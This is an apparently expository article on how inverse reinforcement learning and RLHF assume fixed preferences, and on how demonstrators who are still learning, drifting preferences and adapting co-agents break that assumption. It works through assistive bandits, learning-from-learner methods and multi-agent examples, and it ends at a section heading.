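# How co-learning agents and adapting people break the fixed-target assumptions of value learning

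## What do preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning assume stays fixed?

Value learning means inferring what a person or agent wants from behaviour, comparisons or corrections, so that an AI system can act on it. Engineers use it because many goals, such as a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, are hard to write down but can be demonstrated. The usual approach takes a record of someone's choices and searches for a single *reward function*, a function giving a number to each situation and action, that would explain the whole record. Using one function is reasonable if the person's wants, way of acting and surroundings all stayed the same while the record was made, but often they did not.

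*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) gives the example of a personal robot that helps someone organise a desk. The robot observes which layouts the person chooses and infers that they like the ones they choose most. But the person is still experimenting. They may choose one layout most often in the first fortnight only because they tried it first, and the robot then learns a wrong preference from accurate observations. If the robot starts putting things back in that layout, the person's next choices are partly a response to the robot, which goes on learning from them.

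### One reward, one policy, one environment

Formal work describes the situation of the *demonstrator* (the person or agent whose behaviour is the data) as a Markov decision process, or MDP. This is a model of one agent choosing in sequence. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it and then following its policy:

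$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

A process is *stationary* if the probabilities governing it do not change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) stresses that an MDP is stationary by definition. Its next state may be random, but the probabilities of moving from one state to another under a given action must stay the same.

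Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes the other way, from observed behaviour back to a reward function. For that it needs a model of how reward produces behaviour, including bad choices. The common one is the Boltzmann rule:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(s,a'))}$$

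Here $\theta$ labels a candidate reward function and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, they pick the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 3$.

Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that people choose optimally, given shocks to their payoffs that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the entropy-based version of IRL coincide under suitable scaling. In the economists' version, the only errors the formula allows are new, independent shocks at each date. It therefore cannot represent a persistent error, such as avoiding a good desk layout for a month because the first attempt went badly.

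Bayesian IRL puts the rule to work. It starts with prior probabilities $P_0(\theta)$ over candidate reward functions and updates them on the observed data $D$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P_0(\theta) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

When the data are comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model does the same job. Show a person two stretches of behaviour, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, and write $G_\theta(\zeta)$ for the discounted reward that each one accumulates. Then

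$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G_\theta(\zeta_2))}{\exp(\beta\, G_\theta(\zeta_1)) + \exp(\beta\, G_\theta(\zeta_2))}$$

This model is also usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where annotators pick the better of two answers from a language model, as the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

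### Where the time index went

Write out the environment as well, and the standard likelihood of a demonstrator's choices is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t;\, T)$$

Time only indexes the data. Every factor contains the same $\theta$, the same rule for turning $\theta$ into action, and the same $T$. Kang's set-up makes this assumption explicit by treating the data as independent draws from the behaviour of a single expert policy. In RLHF, the factors are Bradley–Terry probabilities, which also share one $\theta$. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes this as an implicit assumption that human preferences are stable and homogeneous enough for a single global objective.

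Researchers have relaxed the assumption that all demonstrators are alike more readily than the assumption that each one stays the same over time. For instance, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) learns from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality. This accommodates differences between people, but a single person whose level changes during the recording would presumably have to count as several demonstrators, and someone would have to mark where each change occurs.

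The assumption persists after data collection. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model) fix the signal when annotators give it, so the deployed system optimises for preferences as they were at that time. Similarly, in personalised assistants, the currently inferred preferences become the target. An online variant of RLHF that keeps collecting comparisons has more recent data, but it still assumes fixed preferences if it pools the batches under one reward function.

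The standard model can still be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips, the largest published use of IRL they know of. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters and improved overall route quality by 16–24%. Tastes in routes may well be steady enough over the relevant period, but a good fit to the pooled data cannot by itself show that they are.

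$L(\theta)$ is a product over the state–action pairs in the record, so reordering them does not change its value. Suppose someone picks desk layout A on 50 mornings and layout B on the next 50, and the mornings are otherwise the same. The best-fitting Boltzmann model gives the two layouts equal value, so it represents a person who switched once as someone who is indifferent and chooses at random each morning.

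### Three things that can move

The general case puts the time indices back:

$$L = \prod_t \pi_{\theta_t,\,k_t}\!\left(a_t \mid s_t;\, T,\, \pi^{-i}_t\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is what the demonstrator wants at time $t$, $k_t$ is what they know and can do, and $\pi^{-i}_t$ is the set of policies followed by everyone except the demonstrator, who is agent $i$. The standard likelihood is the special case in which all three are constant. A change in any one of them can make that likelihood wrong, and the 100 mornings are consistent with a change in any of the three.

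In one, the person has discovered that layout B is easier on their back. They wanted comfort all along, so $\theta$ is constant and $k_t$ has changed. The right inference is that B was better from the start and the first 50 choices were mistakes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, list more everyday examples: a person who gets quicker at a robotics task while demonstrating it, a listener who does not yet know whether they enjoy a genre of music, and a labeller who understands the instructions only after some examples.

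In another case, the person used to care most about a tidy look and now cares more about elbow room. This is *preference drift*, a change over time in the reward function that best describes a person's judgements. Layout A suited the person earlier but no longer does. None of the choices was a mistake, and a reward function averaged over the two periods would not describe the person's preferences in either one.

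Alternatively, a colleague who shares the desk may have started stacking files where layout A needs space. This changes the colleague's policy, $\pi^{-i}_t$, but not the person's wants or skills. Layout B is better for as long as the colleague keeps doing this, so an assistant that concluded "prefers B" would be wrong once the colleague leaves.

The choices alone do not distinguish between these explanations, and the assistant should act differently under each. Letting the reward vary freely with every index makes the problem worse, because each new choice then adds a new unknown. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point for rewards that vary over time, where ambiguity can enter at every step. It limits the ambiguity by adding structure, such as a preference for explanations in which the reward switches few times. Any method that tracks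 change needs some assumption of this kind about how change happens.

Putting $\theta$ and $k$ into the state makes the process stationary again. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does something close to this. Its "dynamic reward MDP" has a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ that updates the world and the person's evaluations together, with $\theta$ standing for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. But an observer cannot see the added part of the state, so the inference is no easier. Carroll and colleagues also argue that this approach does not settle which score the AI should use if the person would score the same event differently at different times.

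### Fixed rules, moving environment

An MDP has only one agent, so the third index requires a different model. A *Markov game* is a sequential decision problem in which several agents act and each agent's outcome depends on what all of them do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines it by a set of agents $1,\dots,N$, a shared set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, a reward function $R^i$ for each agent, and a discount factor. The rules are stationary, as in an MDP.

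For one agent inside the game they do not look stationary. Agent $i$ controls only $a^i$. The transition probabilities it actually faces are an average over what the others do:

$$T^i_t(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}_t(a^{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

The $T$ on the right has no time index, so the time index on the left comes entirely from the other agents' policies, $\pi^{-i}_t$. The same averaging applies to agent $i$'s reward. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, an agent's expected return can therefore change even when the game and the agent's own policy stay the same.

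A made-up commute shows the size of the effect. The highway takes $10 + 20x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of other drivers using it, and the back road always takes 25. With half the other drivers on the highway it takes 20 minutes, and a driver who wants only to save time should use it. Suppose the others' navigation apps then learn to favour the highway, and $x$ climbs to 0.9. Now it takes 28 minutes and the same driver switches to the back road. The formula for travel time has not changed and neither has the driver's goal. An observer who still has the highway down as a 20-minute trip will see someone choosing a road that is five minutes slower, and may credit them with a love of scenery. (Recording current traffic as part of the state would cure this particular error. The general problem is with whatever the recorded state leaves out.)

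Other agents make a learner's environment non-stationary when they change their policies, but not when they react according to a fixed policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's last move. It responds to everything the opponent does, but its rule is the same in every round, so a learner that includes the last move in the state faces an ordinary MDP. Single-agent methods suffice whenever the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones. An *independent learner* treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment, an assumption that holds only if they have stopped learning. If they haven't, it may fail to converge, although Zhang and colleagues note that it often does tolerably well in practice. A value learner makes the same assumption indirectly when it fits one $T$ to a demonstrator living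 among learners.

### Change from outside and change the learner causes

The cause of a change also matters. Some change would happen whatever the learner did, such as the slow drift of an ageing population or the sudden shocks from new technology or ecological crisis that Tomašev and colleagues model. Other change happens because of the learner. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define *endogenous nonstationarity* as the case where deploying a policy changes the transition probabilities, or the stand-in for reward that the system optimises, because other agents adapt to it. They write this as $P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \neq P(s' \mid s,a)$, meaning that the transition probabilities depend on the policy $\pi$ under study.

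They illustrate this with radiology. Junior radiologists train on images annotated by an AI system and learn to look for the patterns it marks. Senior radiologists lose practice and catch fewer of the errors the system misses. Doctors confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from those confirmations, so rising agreement between them would be weak evidence of rising accuracy.

A rough test for whether a change comes from outside is whether it would have occurred had the learner behaved differently. The answer depends on the learner. For a firm that buys traffic logs and only studies them, drivers adapting to one another is outside change. Once the firm's own route recommendations steer those drivers, it causes part of their adaptation. An assistant can cause change in any of the three indices by teaching a person something ($k_t$), shifting what they want ($\theta_t$), or setting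 off responses among the people and programs around them ($\pi^{-i}_t$).

A learner can respond to outside change by replacing its old data with new data, which are at least evidence about the world as it is now. When the change is endogenous, the new data are evidence only about the world under the current system, so they go out of date again when the system is updated.

### Ambiguity when nothing moves

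A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single out the true function, or one equivalent for the purpose. In IRL, the reward function is generally not identifiable, even if the demonstrator and the world stay fixed.

Take any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state and define a new reward

$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[\Phi(s')]$$

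Kang gives a short proof that $R$ and $\tilde R$ produce identical behaviour. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the Boltzmann rule by $\exp(\beta\Phi(s))$, which drops out. If the transitions and discount factor are known, the converse also holds for the entropy-based model: two rewards of this form that yield the same policy must differ by some such $\Phi$. Behaviour shows which action looks better in a given state, but not how much of its appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from later reward.

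Suppose a woman walks to the library every morning and returns home before the next morning. She might value being in the library at 1 and the walk there at 0, or the walk at 0.9 and being in the library at 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these two accounts differ only by potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to $-1$ at the library and 0 elsewhere, so they always predict the same choices with the same frequencies.

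Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves, and find that comparisons leave less than demonstrations. Unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length would determine the reward of every possible transition, provided the noise has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. The noise is informative because how often a person reverses a judgement shows how close the two options are. Measuring that frequency requires asking the same person about the same pair repeatedly, which assumes that the person does not change in the meantime.

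Economists usually settle the matter by fiat, setting the reward of one designated action in each state to a known value. Often there is no need to settle it, because rewards that differ only by $\Phi$ recommend the same behaviour, and either will do for an assistant that operates in the environment where it learned. But they are equivalent only under the transition probabilities used to build them. If the library closes, the woman who valued the library stays at home and the woman who valued the walk still goes out. More generally, if the transitions change from $T_1$ to $T_2$, the learned reward $\tilde R$ acts like the true one plus an error of

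$$\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[\Phi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{T_1}[\Phi(s')]\right)$$

and the original data put no limit on $\Phi$. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to: wherever the transitions have changed, the learned reward can be essentially anything. So the ambiguity that IRL can ignore in a fixed environment turns into wrong decisions in a moving one.

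Change can also help the learner. If someone had watched the woman on the morning after the library closed, that one choice would have told them more than her previous thousand. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for much the same reason, and Giles and Chan found in simulations that a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal preferences that one who has finished learning never would.

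## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is still learning?

Suppose a person's wants and surroundings stay fixed and only their knowledge changes, so that $k_t$ changes while $\theta$ does not. There is still one correct reward function for an observer to find, but some standard methods converge to a wrong answer no matter how much data they get. An observer with a good model of how the person learns can sometimes do better than it would with an expert.

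### Helping someone who does not yet know what they like

A multi-armed bandit is a simple model of learning by trial. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and each arm gives a random reward from its own unknown distribution. In the assistive version that Chan and colleagues introduced, a person and a robot share the task. Each round, the person requests an arm, based on which arms have been pulled so far and the rewards they gave. The robot then chooses which arm to pull, and may overrule the request. The person experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the requests and its own pulls, so it can learn which arms are good only from the requests.

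*Regret* here is the reward lost compared with pulling the best arm every time. Chan and colleagues call the pair consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero.

Take first a person who already knows the best arm and sometimes slips. Each request is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the best arm $j^*$ is the most common request. A robot can then simply pull whichever arm the person has requested most often. If $f_i$ is the frequency of requests for arm $i$ and $\mu_i$ is its average reward, the expected regret over any number of rounds is at most

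$$\sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu_{j^*} - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

With two arms worth 0.8 and 0.5, and a person who asks for the better one 90% of the time, this comes to 0.75, the reward lost by playing the worse arm for two and a half rounds. Anyone learning a bandit from scratch faces a harder problem, because for some reward values their regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

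Now suppose the person is learning to choose between two options. They know the safe one is always worth 0.5. They haven't tried the other, which pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.8 on average. The person is a greedy learner who tries the new option once and then asks for whichever option has the best average so far.

With probability 0.2, the first try pays nothing. The new option's average is now 0, so in round two the person asks for the safe one. The robot has counted one request for each and, if ties go to the latest request, pulls the safe option too. The person finds out nothing more about the new option and asks for the safe one again. From here on neither of them has any reason to change, and the pair loses 0.3 a round for ever. (A later run of bad luck can have the same effect, so the total chance of getting stuck is slightly above 0.2.)

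After 1,000 rounds the robot has seen 999 requests for the safe option and one for the other. Under the Boltzmann rule this is overwhelming evidence that the safe option is better, and each new round adds to it. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that, on some bandits, a greedy learner and a robot that copies the most frequent request are together inconsistent. An expert's slips average out because each is independent of the last, but a learner's mistake affects what they see next, so it can keep them from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

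The robot can fix this without seeing a reward. Suppose it pulls the new option on rounds 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, regardless of what the person asks for. That makes about 1,000 of the first million rounds, so the average loss per round from these trials tends to zero. But the number of trials grows without limit, and the person's average for the new option approaches 0.8. They start asking for it, and eventually most of their requests are right. Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule like this works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The proof assumes that trying the new option teaches the person about their tastes without changing them, which is a less safe assumption for music or news than for desk layouts.

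### Poor learners who are easy to help

A person who learns well alone is not necessarily easier to assist. The *win-stay-lose-shift* strategy repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls, the other does so on 50%, and both give 0 otherwise. Someone following this strategy alone chooses the worse arm two sevenths of the time and never improves, so they earn about 0.09 less per round than if they always chose the better arm.

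Their requests, however, reveal every reward. They ask for the same arm again if the robot's last pull gave a reward of 1, and for a different arm if it gave 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct the whole history and run the best available bandit algorithm on it, so the pair can match the lowest regret that any learner could achieve with direct access to the rewards. A greedy learner's requests carry less information, because after ten wins in a row, a loss does not change what they ask for.

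Chan and colleagues also show that for the robot to pull the wrong one of $N$ arms with probability at most $f$, the requests must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which arm is best. In their simulations, the more information a strategy's first five requests carried, the lower the regret of the assisted pair, with a correlation of −0.82 across twelve strategies.

Those simulations used four arms with all-or-nothing rewards and ran for 50 rounds. The researchers trained a neural network to play the robot for each kind of simulated person. With the robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift reached a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The researchers then repeated the simulations with a robot trained on the assumption that the person already knew the best arm and occasionally made mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared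 with having no robot.

| How the person really chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes an expert who slips |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms it has tried little) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
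| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored learning, people did worse with it than without it in four cases out of five. The loss in the last row under the right model reflects imperfect training, since the robot could have just obeyed. The wrong model of learning can also do harm. A robot trained to help Thompson samplers left the mostly greedy person 2.18 worse off. But the robot trained on the mostly greedy person helped all four learners who had room to improve, so a rough model may sometimes be enough.

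Even an exact model of someone's errors does not guarantee that a robot can help them much. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a learner who overweights losses and small probabilities. They gave the robot the exact form of this bias and let it observe which class of outcome occurred. Where the riskier arm was better, assistance raised the average return from 81.98 to 84.12, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. An unbiased learner earned 100.44. Where the safer arm was better, correcting the bias slightly lowered the return.

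### What a change in behaviour reveals

Giles and Chan study a passive observer that sees the person's actions and their outcomes, but not how much the person liked those outcomes. Their algorithm keeps a simulated learner for every candidate reward function. After each demonstration, it computes how probable the person's actions were under each simulated learner's current policy and updates the candidates' probabilities accordingly. Before the next demonstration, it trains each simulated learner on the rewards that its candidate function would have assigned to what happened.

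Their smallest example has two actions. Action A usually yields an apple and action B usually yields a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are swapped. The observer sees two rounds and has to infer which fruit the person prefers. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the choice of action doesn't affect the chance of getting either fruit. A person who knows this chooses at random, so the observer learns nothing about their preference. A person who doesn't know it might choose A, get an apple, and then lean towards A if they like apples or away from it if they don't. Their second choice is then evidence of which fruit they prefer, even though they are wrong to think the action matters. When $\epsilon$ is small, the informed person is the more informative one to watch, because their choices reveal their preference from the first round, whereas the learner starts with no opinion about the actions.

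Learning can even resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Settled behaviour could not show whether the woman who walked to the library valued the library at 1 or the walk at 0.9. Suppose she is new in town, treats each day as a separate trial, and values everything at 0 until she has tried it. She learns by a simple version of *Q-learning*, in which, after each action, she sets its value to the reward it brought plus $\gamma$ times her existing estimate for the place it led to.

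On the first day she goes to the library. If she loves walking, the walk's value is now 0.9. If she loves the library, the walk's value stays at 0, because the walk brought no reward and led to a place she still valued at 0. Only her estimate for being in the library changes, rising to 1. With $\beta = 3$, and staying at home worth 0, she sets out on the second morning with probability 94% if she loves walking and 50% if she loves the library. If she stays at home that morning, the odds that she loves the library rather than walking rise about eightfold. After a second trip, her estimate for the walk is also 0.9 if she loves the library, and from then on the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

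The shaping term cancels only once the learner has learned all the values. Before then, some estimates include it and others do not. How much this reveals depends on the learning rule. If she credited the walk with everything that followed it that day, its value would be 0.9 after one trip on either account, and her behavior on the second morning would not show which account is right.

Giles and Chan tested the effect in a small environment with four reward functions that all produce the same settled behaviour. They ran ten experiments of 500 demonstrations each. The observer's probabilities never changed when the demonstrator had finished learning, but when the demonstrator was still learning, with $\beta = 5$, the probability of the true reward function approached 1.

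The larger test was a 5×5 grid with one hole and two rewarding squares, each worth between 0 and 4, giving 25 candidate reward functions. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. Over 150 runs, a Q-learning demonstrator was more informative than a settled one when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but less informative when they were precise ($\beta = 10$). In randomly generated environments, each demonstration from a learner revealed less than one from a settled demonstrator, but a series of the learner's demonstrations revealed more in total. A settled demonstrator keeps showing a good route, while a learner reacts to many different outcomes, including bad ones.

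This advantage depends on modelling the learning. The observer initially gave the true reward function a probability of 4%, and when it treated the Q-learner as settled, 181 demonstrations barely raised that probability. Treating a settled demonstrator as a learner did about as badly. Getting the details of the learning wrong mattered much less. Giles and Chan varied a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how far the credit for an outcome spreads back over earlier actions. When the learner's $\lambda$ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8.

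The error from ignoring learning was largest for the earliest demonstrations and shrank as behaviour settled. Giles and Chan take this to justify the common approach of letting demonstrators practise before recording starts. Leaving practice unrecorded reduces the error for an observer that assumes an expert, but it also discards data that an observer with a model of learning could use. In some of their experiments, the early demonstrations were the most informative, because fewer past experiences could explain each change in behaviour.

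All these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer knew in advance what type of learning rule they used. Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn even roughly this way.

### How much exploration an observer needs

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the less any demonstrator explores in a bandit problem, the less accurately any observer can estimate the rewards. An efficient learner is therefore a poor source of information about the options it rejects.

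Guo and colleagues show that an observer can recover all the rewards when the demonstrator is an *upper-confidence-bound* learner. This learner scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having few trials, then picks the arm with the highest score. It drops a terrible arm quickly but returns many times to one that is nearly as good as the best. Over $T$ rounds, the number of times it tries an arm that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ grows roughly as $\log T / \Delta^2$, so an arm that is 0.1 worse gets about nine times as many tries as one that is 0.3 worse. An observer who knows the rule can work back from the counts to the gaps. The estimators that Guo and colleagues build for such learners achieve the best possible trade-off between how much the learner explores and how accurately the observer can estimate the rewards.

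In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a learner's preferences without knowing its learning algorithm. They first consider a *no-regret learner*, which is any learner whose average regret falls to zero over time. An observer who watches a single learner and knows only this guarantee can identify the best action and nothing more. The proof uses a learner that picks the same action every time. It has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good, so the observer cannot tell which is true.

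Finding the best action is easy. If rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, an observer who always predicts the learner's last choice loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. That is enough to imitate the learner, but not to decide what to do if the favourite option becomes unavailable.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule throughout, using estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can ignore the learning and recover the reward up to a constant by counting how often the learner has taken each action and inverting the Boltzmann rule. The early mistakes stay in the count but make up a shrinking share of it. If the learner's accumulated error after $t$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{t}$, the average error per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, from a tenth after 100 rounds to a hundredth after 10,000.

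This is consistent with the copying robot's failure. The greedy learner stopped trying the better option after one bad result, whereas a Boltzmann learner with a fixed $\beta$ keeps trying every option. It therefore never stops making mistakes, and the observer learns about the inferior options from them. The observer needs to know $\beta$, and the error bound grows quickly for actions that the learner rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule is not itself a model of learning or exploration, so they have to assume separately that the estimates converge.

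### Inferring the reward from the updates

Several algorithms use the steps between one policy and the next as their data. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach with the example of Bob, who watches Alice learn an unfamiliar board game and tries to work out the rules and then beat her. The paper assumes that the learner works out the value $Q^{\pi_1}$ of each action under its current policy $\pi_1$, then switches to a policy $\pi_2$ that chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha)$. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$ and values that include a bonus for keeping choices varied.

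The observer reverses this step. The logarithm of $\pi_2$, multiplied by $\alpha$, equals $Q^{\pi_1}$ up to a constant in each state. Subtracting the part of $Q^{\pi_1}$ that comes from later rewards leaves the immediate reward, up to shaping:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right]$$

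The KL term measures how much the learner's policy changed in the next state. If the learner has stopped changing, this term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a settled demonstrator. Otherwise, two consecutive policies are enough if the observer also knows $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities.

In a grid world where Jacq and colleagues met these conditions exactly, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. An observer trained on the recovered reward reached the optimum of 5.68. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only samples of behaviour and the wrong value of $\alpha$, and tried learners with four learning rules. The observer beat the learner in three cases and scored slightly lower than the learner, 3.65 against 3.99, when the learner used Q-learning.

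Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots, scoring the observer's performance on a scale where 0 is the first policy it saw and 1 is the last. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the four robots. Beating these learners is less impressive than beating an expert, because they had stopped well short of expert performance, but ordinary imitation would not be expected to do it. On the fourth robot, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99. The researchers suspect the hopper fell so often early in training that the observer inferred that falling was rewarding.

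The learner in this model doesn't yet know how to act best, but it knows the exact value of every action under its current policy. The model therefore excludes the person who gave up on a good option after one unlucky try. The exact values also explain why the method recovers the reward only up to shaping, even though Giles and Chan's observer could sometimes do better. Shaping cancels at every stage when the learner's values are always exact, and the woman's second morning was informative only because her values were incomplete.

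Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the requirement that each policy improve on the last. They assume that the learner adjusts its policy parameters $w$ in the direction that most increases its expected reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$. Each update then has the form

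$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha_t\, \nabla\psi_t\, \omega$$

where $\alpha_t$ is now the learning rate and $\nabla\psi_t$ describes how the expected features respond to the parameters. The weights follow by least squares. With one parameter and one feature, a learning rate of 0.1 and a response of 0.2, a parameter change of 0.06 implies a weight of 3. If the learning rate is unknown, a rate of 0.05 and a weight of 6 fit equally well, so the observer can recover the relative sizes of the weights but not their overall scale.

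An observer would rarely have access to the parameters, so Ramponi and colleagues estimate them by behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the actions in each batch of data. Their error bounds show that watching more updates cannot fully make up for poor estimates of the response. Improving those estimates requires more data from each policy. In simulation, the method recovered good weights from four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow the gradient. It also succeeded on the hopper, where Jacq and colleagues' method had failed, but the researchers helped it there by supplying suitable features and leaving out the first ten learning steps as too noisy.

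Because good features are difficult to choose, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace them with a neural network in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*. A learner may produce only one short trajectory before its policy changes, so they also pool consecutive trajectories into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. Small bundles give noisy estimates, while large ones mix different policies. The method requires the learner to follow a known gradient rule at a known, small learning rate, and the observer to see every state and action.

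On a 7×7 grid, with bundles of 15 trajectories, a policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, about the same as the original learner's 57.5. The average fell to 46.9 when the cloned network had twice as many hidden units as the learner's. The first 750 of the learner's 5,000 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward.

Later work relaxes other parts of the set-up. In *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023) extend Jacq and colleagues' method to several agents that learn at once while inferring one another's rewards. Their derivation assumes that each agent follows a particular update rule, but not that the update leaves the agent better off, which nobody can guarantee when the other agents are changing too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also studies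 agents that follow gradients, and keeps the observer's step size constant so that its estimate can track a reward that occasionally jumps.

For human demonstrators, the main difficulty is that nobody knows the update rule. The method of Kim and colleagues doesn't require one. It needs only an upper limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so a new demonstrator can narrow the set but never widen it. They prove that the set can shrink to the right answer even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour. For a single learner, the limits would have to get stricter from the early attempts to the late ones. A limit that is too loose wastes information, but one that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and more data won't correct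 that error.

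## What goes wrong when the other agents around the demonstrator keep changing?

When the policies $\pi^{-i}_t$ of the people and programs around a demonstrator keep changing, the demonstrator can mislead an observer even if their own wants and knowledge stay fixed and they respond well at every moment.

Suppose Ana eats lunch in either the canteen or the park, and prefers by 1 unit whichever place her friend Ben is in. She has to choose before she knows where he has gone, but she knows his habits. She follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 2$.

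At first Ben goes to the canteen on 90% of days. On average the canteen is then worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ more to Ana than the park, and she picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.6})$, or about 0.83. Later Ben goes to the park on most days and the canteen on only 10%, and Ana's probability of picking the canteen falls to 0.17. If the record covers both periods equally, she ate in the canteen half the time. An observer who logged only Ana's lunches would infer that she is indifferent between the two places.

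Ana is indifferent to the places themselves, but the inference predicts her behaviour badly. When she knows Ben will be in the canteen, she goes there with probability 0.88, not the predicted 0.5. More data of the same kind would not help, because the estimate depends on Ben's timetable. For example, if three quarters of the record came from the first period, the observer would infer that Ana mildly likes the canteen, with a value of about 0.35.

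### One opponent gives one equation

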